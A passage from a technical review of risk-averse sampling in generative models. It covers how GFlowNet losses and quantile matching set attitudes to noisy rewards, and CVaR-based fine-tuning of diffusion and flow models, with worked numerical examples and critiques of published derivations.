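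Zhang and colleagues' experiment only partly fits Proposition 1. They used a grid with several high-reward regions, some of them risky. Rewards in the risky regions worked as in the lottery, except that the normal reward was 0.6 instead of 2.6 in some places. CVaR at 0.1 entered risky regions least often, and every method still found all the safe ones. However, Zhang and colleagues say the standard GFlowNet performed much like their risk-neutral method, which weights by the mean. Under Proposition 1, the standard network should enter the risky regions noticeably less often than the risk-neutral one. Incomplete training might explain the difference, but they don't discuss it.

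### Other losses, other attitudes

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Squared Error*, observe that earlier GFlowNet work had always used the squared log difference, although many other losses would work. When rewards are fixed, any convex function of this difference with its minimum at zero has the right optimum. They wanted losses that would encourage either exploration or exploitation, but when rewards are noisy, the choice of loss also determines how the sampler treats risk.

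One of the alternatives is e^t − t − 1, where t = log R − log F. It corresponds to the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one the squared loss reduces. Its average over the noise is E[R]/F + log F plus a constant. This average is smallest when F = E[R], so training with this loss weights the lottery by its mean. Changing the sign of t gives another valid loss, whose optimum is the harmonic mean, 1/E[1/R].

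| Penalty for flow F and noisy reward R | Weight learned for the lottery | Share against a sure 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (F − R)² | 1.85 | 42% |
| e^t − t − 1 | 1.85 | 42% |
| (log F − log R)² | 0.98 | 27% |
| e^(−t) + t − 1 | 0.31 | 11% |
| (F/R − 1)² | 0.11 | 4% |

The first and last penalties come from *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025), a theoretical study that writes its losses without logarithms. Its flow matching loss uses the first penalty, and its trajectory balance loss uses the last. Both are correct when rewards are fixed, but noisy rewards lead them to almost opposite attitudes to risk, and the ratio form is nearly as cautious as CVaR at 0.1. Proposition 1 therefore doesn't apply to Yu's versions of these losses.

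An optional small constant in the original flow-matching loss has a similar side effect. Bengio and colleagues describe adding this constant, δ, to both flows inside the logarithms so that very small flows count for less. It doesn't change the optimum when rewards are fixed, but when they are noisy, setting δ = 1 raises the lottery's weight from 0.98 to 1.52 and its share from 27% to 37%.

### Averse in R, neutral in r

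Whether the geometric mean is too cautious depends on which quantity the developer values. Many samplers start from a score r and set R = exp(r/τ). Because log R = r/τ, Proposition 1 gives a weight of exp(E[r]/τ), which depends only on the mean score, so a trained network that is risk-averse in R is risk-neutral in r.

If a developer sees the proposition as a defect and switches to a loss that learns E[R], the sampler becomes risk-seeking in r. Suppose the lottery's scores r are now 2.6 and 0.1, and the safe molecule always scores 1.85, the lottery's mean. The standard GFlowNet draws the two equally often. A sampler that weights by the mean of exp(r/τ) draws the lottery 61% of the time at τ = 1 and 76% at τ = 0.5, because the exponential gives disproportionate weight to the good outcome, and more so as τ falls.

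In some problems, neutrality in log R is exactly right. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) trains a GFlowNet to draw statistical models in proportion to their probability given the data. The log-reward is a sum over all the observations, which is slow to compute for a large dataset, so the method takes a random batch and scales its contribution up to the size of the full dataset. The resulting estimate of log R is noisy but correct on average, so the squared log loss still leads to the right distribution. Averaging R itself would lead to the wrong distribution. If the error in log R were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the average of R would be about 90 times too high, and it would be inflated most for models with noisier estimates.

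The geometric mean is harder to justify when a laboratory is interested in the measured R itself. It may suit a cautious chemist, but only by coincidence, since nobody chose it.

### Risk aversion and low temperature

Lowering τ also makes low-reward objects rarer, so it can be mistaken for risk aversion. To distinguish them, suppose the lottery's good outcome is 4 instead of 2.6, which raises its mean to 2.83, above the sure 2.6. Dividing τ by four raises every weight to the fourth power.

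| Risk measure | Lottery's share | Share after raising the weights to the fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 52% | 58% |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 39% | 14% |
| Geometric mean | 34% | 6% |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 3.7% | 0.0002% |

With mean-based weights, lowering the temperature makes the sampler draw the gamble more often, because it enlarges the differences between the weights without changing their order. The risk measure determines which object has the largest weight.

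The order of the two operations also matters. If a developer raises each measured reward to the fourth power before taking the mean, rather than after, the lottery's share rises from 58% to 80%. With CVaR at 0.5 it rises from 14% to 69%, so a sampler meant to be cautious now prefers the lottery. The average still includes the bad outcome, but the fourth power has raised the good one from 4 to 256. The geometric mean gives the same share in either order.

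Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets*, apply the risk measure before the temperature. Their application is drug design for a protein that changes shape. A candidate molecule gets one score for each shape, and each shape is weighted by how often the protein takes it. CVaR concentrates on the shapes where the candidate scores worst. The scores contain no noise, so the uncertainty is about which shape the protein will be in. A second setting allows for errors in the weights by taking the worst result over all reweightings within a chosen distance of the original weights.

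The researchers tested this on synthetic problems small enough to list every candidate and calculate its exact probability. When a candidate only had to do well on every shape, sampling by the weighted average put 2.5% of the probability on fully satisfactory candidates. The best combination of the two risk settings raised this to 6.3%, so over 90% of draws still fell short. In a version that also disqualified any candidate whose combined score fell below a floor, the best combination raised the figure from 5.8% to 60%. Choosing the best combination after seeing the results could exaggerate these gains, but a setting the researchers chose in advance did equally well in the floor version. Because the floor applies to the risk-adjusted score, stricter risk settings probably helped partly by disqualifying more candidates.

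### What a sampling weight requires

A sampler that draws objects in proportion to their values depends on the ratios between those values, whereas a maximiser needs only their ranking. The four coherence axioms therefore matter differently for a sampler. Monotonicity still makes sense, since an object that is better than another in every case should not be sampled less often. The values must also be non-negative, because they determine probabilities. CVaR of a positive R meets this requirement, but CVaR of a score r can be negative.

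Positive homogeneity becomes essential when sampling, because it ensures that changing the units of R multiplies every weight by the same number and leaves the odds unchanged. The geometric mean and the coherent measures have this property, but exponential utility does not. With λ = 1, its certainty equivalent gives the original lottery 30% of the draws against a sure reward of 2.6, but multiplying all rewards by 10 reduces that share to 8%.

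CVaR is translation invariant, so adding 1 to every reward never changes a CVaR maximiser's choice, but it does change a sampler's probabilities. At level 0.1, the lottery's weight rises from 0.1 to 1.1 and the other option's from 2.6 to 3.6, which raises the lottery's share of samples from 3.7% to 23%.

Yu derives limits on how much noise can disturb a GFlowNet. These limits loosen as the smallest reward shrinks, in one case with the inverse fourth power of that reward, so he recommends adding a small positive constant to all rewards. That may stabilise training, but it also changes the target distribution and weakens any aversion to the worst outcomes. For rescaling, Yu prefers multiplication, which preserves the odds. However, multiplying rewards after measuring them also multiplies the noise, so his limits don't change.

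If the developer instead applies the risk measure to r and uses exp(ρ(r)/τ) as the weight, negative values are harmless, and adding a constant to every score does not affect the odds if ρ is translation invariant. But rescaling the scores now changes the odds, because for a homogeneous measure it is equivalent to changing τ.

### Avoiding an object without excluding it

A sampler will eventually draw any object with a positive weight. At a share of 3.7%, the lottery molecule has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws. Small weights also add up, so a sampler can penalise each toxic molecule heavily and still produce mostly toxic ones. If a million toxic molecules each have a weight of 0.0001 and 50 good ones each have a weight of 1, the toxic group has a total weight of 100 against 50, and two draws in three are toxic.

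Sometimes the developer wants a sampler that can still produce rare objects. *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (2026) uses a GFlowNet to generate damaging market scenarios and rewards the high-impact ones. It aims to cover distinct kinds of failure, such as liquidity crises and inflation shocks, so a sampler that dropped one kind would be less useful.

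Excluding an object through its reward requires a weight of exactly zero, but the usual losses fail there because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner instead give disqualified candidates a reward of 0.0001, which makes them rare but still possible. Because all disqualified candidates have the same reward, a network that learns only from its own draws can reach zero loss by sampling just one of them and adjusting its estimate of Z to match. In their hardest test, where 92% of the candidates were disqualified, networks trained this way covered on average only 17% of the good regions. Replaying the best candidates already visited raised this to 39%, and mixing in candidates drawn uniformly from the whole space raised it to almost 100%. The uniform draws exposed the network to rewards it would not have found by itself.

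Hard constraints avoid this problem when the forbidden feature can be detected while the object is being built. The developer can remove the actions that lead to it, for example by never offering a particular chemical group. But docking scores can't be computed until a molecule is complete, so the developer can instead score each finished molecule and discard the failures, which leaves the proportions among the others unchanged. With the million toxic molecules above, this would take about three draws per usable molecule.

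## Quantile flows: learning the whole distribution of a noisy reward

A standard GFlowNet trained on noisy rewards weights each object by its geometric mean reward. A developer who wants a different degree of caution must change the loss and train again. Zhang and colleagues propose quantile matching, in which the network learns the whole distribution of each flow. The developer can then choose the risk measure when drawing samples.

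### A flow at every level

In an ordinary GFlowNet, the network takes a state and a possible next step and returns the flow along that edge. In quantile matching, it also takes a level u between 0 and 1 and returns the flow's u-quantile. For the edge into the lottery molecule, a perfect network returns 0.1 at every level up to 0.3 and 2.6 at every level above that. In practice, the network works with the logarithm of the flow, which makes training more stable. Taking logarithms preserves the order of the outcomes, so the u-quantile of the log-flow is the logarithm of the flow's u-quantile.

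Zhang and colleagues compared two network designs on a 16 × 16 × 16 grid. The first returned 200 quantiles at fixed levels, and the second accepted any level as an input. The second learned faster, so they used it everywhere else. It is also better suited to rare disasters, because the first design's lowest level is 0.5%, and an outcome with a 1 in 1,000 chance lies below that.

Training still compares inflow with outflow, but it reads them at two separate levels, u and v. Write F_u for the network's u-quantile. At a state s′ the error is

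δ(u, v) = log Σ F_v(s′ → s″) − log Σ F_u(s → s′)

with the first sum over the state's children and the second over its parents. At a finished object the noisy reward takes the place of the outflow. The network then pays the pinball loss, a lopsided version of absolute error that statisticians use to estimate quantiles:

ρ_u(δ) = u · |δ| if δ ≥ 0, and (1 − u) · |δ| if δ < 0

Suppose the network's current estimate for the lottery molecule at level 0.2 is 1.0, and each update moves the logarithm of the estimate by 0.1 times the slope of the loss.

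| Reward received | δ | Weight on the error | Loss | Estimate after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.8 | 1.84 | 0.92 |

The bad reward lowers the logarithm by 0.08 and the good one raises it by 0.02, but the bad one turns up less often. The average change is 0.7 × 0.02 − 0.3 × 0.08 = −0.01 per visit, so the estimate drifts down to 0.1, the correct 0.2-quantile. At level 0.5 both steps are 0.05, and the good reward turns up more often, so the estimate climbs to 2.6. In general, the average step is proportional to u minus the fraction of rewards below the estimate, so the estimate settles where that fraction equals u.

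The size of a step doesn't depend on how far the reward is from the estimate, so if the bad reward were 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the estimate at level 0.5 would still climb to 2.6. Under the squared log loss, the same change cuts the molecule's weight by a factor of about eight.

States in the middle of the network have no reward of their own, so the training samples come from the outflow. Drawing v uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking the outflow's v-quantile gives a random draw from the outflow's distribution. Training then fits the inflow at level u to the u-quantile of those draws, as it would with real rewards. Zhang and colleagues drew eight values of u and eight of v at each state on the grids, which gives 64 comparisons, and 16 of each on their larger tasks.

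The pinball loss never reaches zero while the outflow varies, so a network can reduce it either by moving the inflow to the right quantile, as intended, or by making the outflow vary less. The printed algorithm also differentiates through the outflow, which would tend to narrow the learned distributions and so weaken any risk aversion based on them. Treating the outflow as a fixed target during each update avoids this.

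### Why the quantiles can simply be added

The error formula adds quantiles across several edges, but adding quantiles usually doesn't give the quantile of the total, as with the medians of the two independent lotteries. To add independent flows correctly, the network would have to combine their full distributions. Zhang and colleagues note that if flows are stored as histograms, adding M of them takes M − 1 convolutions, which is slow.

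The u-quantiles of the flows add up to the u-quantile of their total if the flows are comonotone. This means that a single number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, sets every flow to its own u-quantile. No flow decreases as u increases, so their total doesn't either. The total is therefore at or below its value at u in a fraction u of draws, which makes that value the total's u-quantile. Zhang and colleagues take this result, called quantile additivity, from earlier work on insurance risks.

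Real measurement errors on two molecules are probably not comonotone, since a failed test on one is little evidence about the other. This doesn't matter, because the sampler produces one molecule at a time and doesn't depend on how the rewards of two molecules vary together, so the shared random number is only a bookkeeping device.

The realistic assumption, that rewards are independent, would lead a risk-averse sampler to favor risky molecules. Suppose one branch has 100 independent lottery molecules and another has 100 molecules that always have reward 1. The total reward in the lottery branch averages 185 and varies little, because good and bad results cancel out, so its CVaR at 0.1 is about 165. A sampler that used this total would enter the lottery branch 62% of the time, although each molecule it sampled there would still fail with probability 30%. Under the comonotone rule, the branch's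 CVaR is 100 × 0.1 = 10, and the sampler enters it 9% of the time.

### What a perfect model samples

If training succeeds completely, the inflow matches the outflow at every level u. The numbers F_u then satisfy the ordinary flow conditions, with the u-quantile of R(x) as the reward for each object x. So the network holds a valid GFlowNet for every level.

Yu writes the flow conditions as a system of linear equations, and averages of solutions to linear equations solve the averaged equations. If g is the distortion function that sets the attitude to risk, averaging the flows gives

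F_g(s → s′) = ∫₀¹ F_{g(u)}(s → s′) du

This is also a valid flow, and the amount that reaches x is the distorted value ρ(R(x)). A policy that chooses each step with probability equal to its share of F_g therefore draws x with probability ρ(R(x)) divided by the sum of the distorted values of all objects.

In a small example tree, branch A leads to the lottery molecule and to a molecule that always has a reward of 1.5. Branch B leads only to a molecule that always has a reward of 2.6.

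| Flow into | Levels up to 0.3 | Levels above 0.3 | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery molecule | 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.85 | 1.10 |
| Sure 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Branch A | 1.6 | 4.1 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Branch B | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Start | 4.2 | 6.7 | 5.95 | 5.20 |

Every column adds up on its own. With CVaR at 0.5, the sampler takes branch A half the time and then picks the lottery molecule with probability 1.10/2.60, so it produces that molecule 21% of the time (1.10/5.20). With the mean, it produces the molecule 31% of the time.

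The training loss doesn't contain g, so in principle a developer could train once and then sample with either CVaR or the mean, as long as training explored the objects needed for both. This works for every measure that averages quantiles, and also for the median, which uses only the flow at level 0.5. It doesn't work for exponential utility, whose certainty equivalent isn't linear in the quantiles.

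This depends on the same assumptions about the network, the training and the measurements as Proposition 1. Zhang and colleagues also assume that quantile functions are continuous, but the lottery's has a jump at 0.3. Quantile functions with jumps can still be added, but a smooth network will blur the jump. The blur hardly affects CVaR at 0.1, which averages only outcomes well below the jump. CVaR at 0.3 averages right up to the jump, so it could wrongly include some of the good outcome.

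Networks with several routes to one object need a further condition. Suppose two routes lead to the lottery molecule, carrying 0.09 and 0.01 at low levels and 0.05 and 2.55 at high levels. The totals, 0.1 and 2.6, are correct, so the loss at the molecule is at its minimum. But the flow on the first route falls as the level rises. One step earlier, the network sorts that flow as an ordinary distribution, so the low levels hold 0.05 there but 0.09 on the next edge. Sorting doesn't change the mean, but a CVaR policy uses only the low levels, so it gets inconsistent flows. Making each route carry the same fraction of the flow at every level would prevent this.

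### The risky grid

Zhang and colleagues tested risk aversion on a version of a standard GFlowNet benchmark. The agent starts in one corner of a grid, increases one coordinate by 1 at each step, and can stop at any cell to collect a reward. The grid has 8 cells along each side and either 2 or 4 dimensions, so 64 or 4,096 cells. High rewards of 2.6 and 0.6 lie near the corners. In the two-dimensional grid, two of the four corners are risky. As in the lottery, they have a 30% chance of giving 0.1 instead of the usual reward.

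They compared the standard GFlowNet with quantile matching under four settings: the plain mean, the probability-weighting curve at 0.71, Wang's distortion at −0.75, and CVaR at 0.1. The violation rate is the share of past samples in which the agent entered a risky region. They plot this rate over training but don't give values in the text. Wang's distortion had a lower rate than every method except CVaR, while the standard GFlowNet, the plain mean, and the probability-weighting curve had similar rates. Risk aversion did not reduce coverage of the safe high-reward regions.

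The ranking does not match what the methods should do in theory. Each corner of the flat grid has one cell that pays 2.6 and three that pay 0.6, so a safe corner has a total weight of 2.6 + 3 × 0.6 = 4.4. By Proposition 1, the standard GFlowNet uses geometric means, which are 0.98 for a risky 2.6 cell and 0.35 for a risky 0.6 cell, so a risky corner has a weight of 0.98 + 3 × 0.35, or about 2.03. Wang's distortion gives the same cells 1.13 and 0.31, and the corner about 2.04. The two methods should therefore visit the risky corners about equally often. If the other 48 cells pay 0.1, as on the usual grid, each method should spend about 23% of its samples in the risky corners, and quantile matching with the plain mean should spend 32%. In four dimensions a corner has fifteen 0.6 cells, and the predicted weight of a risky corner is 6.2 for the standard GFlowNet and 5.7 for Wang's distortion,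 so the gap is still small.

The lower violation rate for Wang's distortion is therefore a second surprise, alongside the standard GFlowNet's similarity to the risk-neutral method.

A difference between versions of the paper might explain both. The published formula averages the sampled quantiles, as the theory requires, but Zhang and colleagues remark beside it that Jensen's inequality makes the estimate too small. That is not true of a plain average, but it is true if one averages the log-quantiles and then exponentiates, as the formula in another version of the paper does. The log version uses a geometric mean in every setting, including the one meant to be neutral.

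| Method | Risky corner's weight, averaging quantiles | Risky corner's weight, averaging log-quantiles | Reported violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GFlowNet | 2.03 | 2.03 | Among the highest |
| Quantile matching, mean | 3.20 | 2.03 | Similar to the standard GFlowNet |
| Quantile matching, probability weighting | 3.36 | 2.24 | Similar to the standard GFlowNet |
| Quantile matching, Wang −0.75 | 2.04 | 1.01 | Lower |
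| Quantile matching, CVaR at 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Lowest |

The log-quantile column reproduces the reported order, with the top three methods close together. Its values are approximate because averages of logarithms, unlike plain averages, don't add up along the branches. On the small tree, a sampler that averaged log-quantiles would draw the lottery molecule 21% of the time, compared with 19% if it sampled in proportion to the geometric mean.

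This is a conjecture about which formula produced the plots, and anyone could check it against the public code. Another possible explanation is that Zhang and colleagues allow a smoothed pinball loss, which makes estimates settle away from the true quantile. With the common Huber version, which is quadratic for errors below 1, the lottery's estimate at level 0.2 would settle at 0.18 instead of 0.1, and the average over all levels would be 1.43 instead of 1.85. That would also bring the "neutral" method closer to the standard one. The violation rate may also include early samples from half-trained networks. And if "entering" a region includes crossing a risky corner on the way elsewhere, the rate depends partly on routes, which the reward doesn't determine.

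Whatever the cause, the experiment is good evidence that CVaR at 0.1 avoids noisy rewards, since it is far below the rest in both columns. The experiment is weak evidence about Wang's distortion, and it doesn't establish that the neutral setting is in fact risk-neutral.

The probability-weighting result is close to the neutral method's because of the particular lottery used, in which the curve changes the weight on the bad outcome only from 0.30 to 0.26. Zhang and colleagues say the closeness matches the theory because the curve is neither concave nor convex, and their slides for a talk label the setting risk-neutral. But a molecule that scores 10 with probability 5% and 0.1 otherwise has a mean of about 0.60, while its value under the same curve is only about 0.20. A developer who chose this setting as a neutral default would lose most of the molecules with a small chance of a high score.

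### Better results even without noise

Quantile matching also did well on tasks with fixed rewards, where every quantile of a correct flow is the same number. On noise-free grids from 8 × 8 × 8 up to 20 × 20 × 20 × 20, Zhang and colleagues found that it matched the target distribution more closely than the older losses and found all the high-reward regions sooner. It also performed better when almost every cell had a reward close to zero. On strings of 120 bits, it found the target patterns in fewer steps, though the best final rewards were similar for all the GFlowNet losses. In a space of about 10¹⁶ molecules, it found more distinct high-scoring candidates than the other methods.

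The bit-string and molecule tasks have too many objects to list, so these results measure what the sampler discovered, not whether it drew objects in the right proportions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning a distribution helps even when the reward is deterministic because predicting many quantiles gives the network more to learn from each path and discourages overfitting. The change of loss could also explain the benefit, since absolute error is less sensitive than squared error to the huge log errors of early training. Their ablations vary the network design, the number of quantile levels and the size of the level encoding, but none tests an ordinary single-valued flow with an absolute-error loss, which would separate the two explanations.

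Their other suggestion is more awkward for a risk-averse user. A network may represent two different states as the same, which makes the outcomes look random even though each state has a fixed reward. Quantile matching can absorb this apparent randomness into the spread of the flow. But a CVaR policy can't distinguish it from noise in the reward, so it would avoid states that the network confuses with bad ones. This may be useful caution, or it may make the sampler miss good molecules that resemble poor ones. Either way, the sampler is averse to a source of randomness that the developer didn't choose.

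### Where the learned tail is weakest

A risk-averse policy relies on the lowest quantiles, which are the hardest to learn. Training draws quantile levels uniformly at random, so the chance that none falls in the lowest tenth is 43% with eight levels and still 19% with 16. If the goal is CVaR at 0.1, a developer could draw more low values of u while still drawing v uniformly, so that the outflow samples remain representative.

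More levels can't make up for missing data. If a molecule fails 1% of the time, 100 tests will show no failure 37% of the time. On the ordinary grids, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy over 200,000 visited states, which would give each cell of a 64-cell grid about 3,000 rewards. A few dozen rewards would be enough to reveal the risky grid's 30% failure rate. In a space of 10¹⁶ molecules, the network will visit most candidates once or never, so its estimate of their worst results is a guess from similar molecules, which is a kind of guess the risky grid doesn't test.

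The learned quantiles can also cross. The network design that Zhang and colleagues describe does not force the output at level 0.4 to be at least as high as the output at 0.2. When the outputs cross, they no longer form a quantile function, the argument for adding them fails, and the value labelled CVaR at 0.1 can exceed the mean. A developer who uses fixed levels can prevent crossing by having the network output the lowest quantile and a series of non-negative increases.

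Reinforcement learning researchers have looked for other ways to represent the distribution of returns. *Value Flows* criticises methods based on a finite set of quantiles because they don't resolve the distribution's fine structure. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FlowIQN, which sorts both the quantile levels and the sampled returns within each group of 32, so that the lowest level trains on the lowest return. In both titles, "flow" means a gradual transformation of random noise into a sample, which is unrelated to the flows of a GFlowNet. Neither method can be applied directly to a GFlowNet, because a GFlowNet also has to add its distributions together at every state.

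Two limits come from the flow-matching approach. Zhang and colleagues assume that each action leads to exactly one next state, so the method handles noise in the reward but not in the outcome of an action. They also say it isn't clear what a trajectory-balance version would mean. A network trained with trajectory balance outputs step probabilities and a single total flow instead of a flow for each edge, and each level u would need different step probabilities.

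### Later work

Quantile matching seems to have had no direct successor. In their 2026 paper, Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner cite three works under the name "quantile flows": the 2017 paper by Bellemare, Dabney and Munos that popularised learning the distribution of returns, the quantile networks that Dabney and colleagues tested on Atari games, and the paper by Zhang and colleagues. The first two are about reinforcement learning and predate GFlowNets.

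The "p-quantile" setting in *QGFN* (2024) addresses a different problem. *QGFN* combines a GFlowNet's policy with an estimate of each action's value, and the p-quantile setting removes the actions with the lowest estimates at the current state. This makes the sampler greedier, but the quantile ranks actions against one another by their estimates, so two actions with the same estimate are treated equally even if one leads to a far noisier reward. The strength of the effect, like g in quantile matching, can be adjusted without retraining.

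Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner take a simpler route to risk aversion. Because their scores contain no noise, they can calculate each candidate's risk-adjusted value first and then train a GFlowNet on that fixed number. They also give the network the risk settings as inputs, so one network can handle different settings. With the same amount of computing, this shared network's errors were 1.4 to 3.4 times as large as those of networks trained for a single setting. The paper describes the risk level in earlier quantile methods as fixed for each run. This is true of the experiments, but quantile matching doesn't need a fixed level in principle, because g is used only to compute the policy from the flows.

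They also tried giving the network an extra input, a margin for noise in the scores. In both problems that disqualified some candidates, the errors exceeded the limit they had set in advance. In one of these problems, even a network trained directly on the exact target distribution had errors above the limit, so better exploration or a better GFlowNet loss would not have been enough.

The same two-stage approach would work for noisy rewards when a laboratory can repeat its tests. The laboratory could test each candidate 50 times, compute CVaR at 0.1 from the five worst results, and train an ordinary GFlowNet with that value as the reward. If this approach and quantile matching both worked perfectly, they would sample from the same distribution, and the two-stage approach would avoid crossing quantiles and inconsistent routes. Quantile matching is better when repeated tests are too expensive,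 because the network can pool single measurements from many similar objects. Its estimate of the worst results then depends on how similar those objects are.

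## Protecting the worst outputs of diffusion and flow models

An image generator can produce both a good picture and a ruined one from the same prompt. If a program scores the pictures, each picture gets the same score every time, so the reward has no noise for quantile flows to learn. The only randomness is in which picture the sampler draws. A risk-averse developer then has to apply CVaR to the scores of all the pictures the model might produce, not to the possible scores of one picture.

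Diffusion models have close relatives called flow models, which also turn noise into objects and are unrelated to GFlowNets. Developers usually fine-tune either kind to raise the mean score r, minus the KL penalty for leaving the pretrained distribution p₀. The risk-averse version replaces only the mean:

maximise  CVaR_α(r) − τ · KL(q ‖ p₀)

The CVaR here is taken over the scores of all samples from q, the sampler's distribution. Without the penalty, always sampling the best object would maximize both objectives. The penalty applies to every departure from the pretrained model, and the two objectives differ in which departures improve the scores enough to justify it.

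### Turning CVaR into an ordinary score

An object's contribution to CVaR depends on what else the sampler makes. A picture that scores 1 counts if it is in the worst tenth of outputs, but stops counting if the sampler makes enough worse pictures. Standard fine-tuning methods need a score that depends only on the object itself.

Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, get one from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. Write t for the target in that formula and [t − r]₊ for the shortfall below it, which is zero when r is at least t. The objective becomes

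max over q and t of { t − (1/α) · E_q[[t − r]₊] − τ · KL(q ‖ p₀) }

The order of two maximisations doesn't matter, so t can be held fixed while q varies. What remains is the usual KL-regularised problem, with −[t − r]₊/α as the score. Its known solution is

q_t(x) = p₀(x) · exp(−[t − r(x)]₊ / (τα)) / Z(t)

where Z(t) makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this back leaves a function of one number:

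F(t) = t + τ · log E_p₀[exp(−[t − r]₊ / (τα))]

The average is over the pretrained model's outputs, so a developer can generate one batch of objects, score them once, and try any number of thresholds on the stored scores. One ordinary fine-tuning run then produces the sampler. Wang and colleagues call this method Tail-aware Flow Fine-Tuning (TFFT).

Objects that score at least t keep the relative probabilities they had in the pretrained model. Each unit by which an object falls short of t counts 1/α times as much as a unit of score does in the ordinary objective, or ten times as much at α = 0.1.

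The slope of F is 1 − P_t(r < t)/α, where P_t is the probability under q_t. At a smooth peak the slope is zero, so exactly a fraction α of the finished sampler's outputs fall below t. The threshold is therefore the finished sampler's α-quantile, which can be much higher than the pretrained sampler's.

### An example with three scores

Suppose a pretrained model produces a failure with score 0 in 5% of cases, an ordinary object with score 1 in 75%, and an excellent one with score 2 in 20%. With τ = 1 and α = 0.1, the best threshold is t = 1. The formula multiplies the probability of failure by exp(−10), or about 0.000045, leaves the other two probabilities unchanged, and then rescales all three.

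| Sampler | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Mean | CVaR at 0.1 | KL from pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5% | 75% | 20% | 1.15 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best for the mean | 1.4% | 57% | 41% | 1.40 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Best for CVaR | 0.0002% | 79% | 21% | 1.21 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The CVaR sampler almost never fails, but it still produces ordinary and excellent objects in the ratio 75 to 20. Its mean reward is 1.21, compared with 1.40 for the mean-maximising sampler, and it stays closer to the pretrained model. If the developer raised τ until the mean-maximising sampler had the same KL divergence of 0.05, that sampler would still fail 2.3% of the time. The CVaR objective therefore removes more failures for the same divergence from the pretrained model.

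### One peak or several

Wang and colleagues find t by following the slope of F uphill. They claim to prove that F is strictly concave, which would mean that it has only one peak and the search can start anywhere. Liang and Yu (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*. They minimise a cost instead of maximising a score, which turns F upside down, and they show that the resulting function is not convex in general.

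In the example, F rises to 0.95 at t = 1, drops to −0.15 near t = 1.35, and climbs again to 0.39 at t = 2. It has two peaks, so Liang and Yu are right. Both papers assume that scores vary continuously, and the example has only three scores, but replacing each one with a narrow band of scores barely changes the shape of F.

The mistake is in the second derivative of F. Raising t has two effects on the share of outputs below it. More objects fall below the line, which increases the share, and the objects already below it get a heavier penalty, which reduces it. Counting both gives

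F″(t) = P_t(1 − P_t)/(τα²) − f_t(t)/α

where P_t is short for P_t(r < t) and f_t(t) is the density of scores at the threshold. Wang and colleagues leave out the density term and give the other term a minus sign. With the correct signs, F is concave at t only if enough outputs score close to t. Wherever the scores have a gap with outputs on both sides, F curves the wrong way.

Liang and Yu also show that there is only one peak if the pretrained density is log-concave, as a bell curve is, and the reward is concave and bounded. The toy problem on which Wang and colleagues tested both tails has a bell-shaped distribution and a linearly increasing reward. It meets these conditions except that its reward is unbounded, so it could not have exposed the error. Real scores may well have gaps. In one set of portraits that Wang and colleagues show, the prompt asked for a fisherman with blue eyes, and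 the low-scoring pictures are those in which his eyes aren't blue.

In the example, a gradient search that starts anywhere above t = 1.35 ends at t = 2. The developer then trains a sampler that makes the excellent object 99.98% of the time. This sampler is worse than its mean and CVaR, both about 2, suggest. Its KL divergence is 1.61, and at τ = 1 that penalty outweighs the improvement. In an image model, a divergence of this size would mean losing four-fifths of what the pretrained model could draw. Checking that t is the 0.1-quantile of the new sampler wouldn't reveal the problem, because both peaks pass this test.

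Lowering τ reduces the penalty on KL divergence, and below τ ≈ 0.64 the second peak, at t = 2, becomes the higher of the two. The best sampler's share of excellent objects then jumps from 21% to almost 100%, whereas the mean-maximising sampler's share rises smoothly from 41% at τ = 1 to 58% at τ = 0.6. Tuning τ for a CVaR objective can therefore cause sudden changes, which a search that always starts from the pretrained quantile, 1 in this case, would miss.

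To fix this, Liang and Yu add a quadratic penalty, (κ/2)(t − c)², that keeps t near a chosen centre c. They then use ternary search, which evaluates the function at two points inside the current interval, discards the outer third next to the worse one, and repeats. For a pure CVaR objective, they guarantee a single optimum if κ > 1/(4τα²).

In the example, the guarantee requires κ above 25, which is high enough that the centre mostly determines the answer. With κ = 25 and c = 1.5, the search returns t ≈ 1.53 and a sampler with 98% excellent objects, for which F is about −0.06 instead of 0.95. In Liang and Yu's own synthetic test, the guarantee would require κ above 6.25, but they used 0.02. They checked the result with a separate global search, which found almost the same threshold. This supports their result, although the theorem doesn't cover the experiment.

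For a single threshold, a simpler safeguard is to evaluate F across the whole range of scores and refine the search around the highest point. Computing F from stored scores takes very little computation. Liang and Yu found that a uniform grid needs more evaluations than ternary search to reach the same precision, but a reasonably fine grid would have found both peaks here.

Finding the right peak matters much more than locating it exactly. Wang and colleagues show that a small error δ in the threshold produces a KL divergence of at most 2δ/(τα) between the intended sampler and the resulting one. In the example, an error of 0.01 would produce a divergence of at most 0.2.

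### Repeated fine-tuning

TFFT simplifies an earlier method that handles many more objectives. De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Density Control*, fine-tune a model in rounds. At the start of each round, they work out how a small change in the probability of each object would change the objective. They use this as the score for an ordinary fine-tuning run, with a KL penalty of weight η for moving away from the previous round's model. For CVaR, an exact round gives

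q_new ∝ q_old^(1 − τ/η) · p₀^(τ/η) · exp(−[t_old − r]₊ / (ηα))

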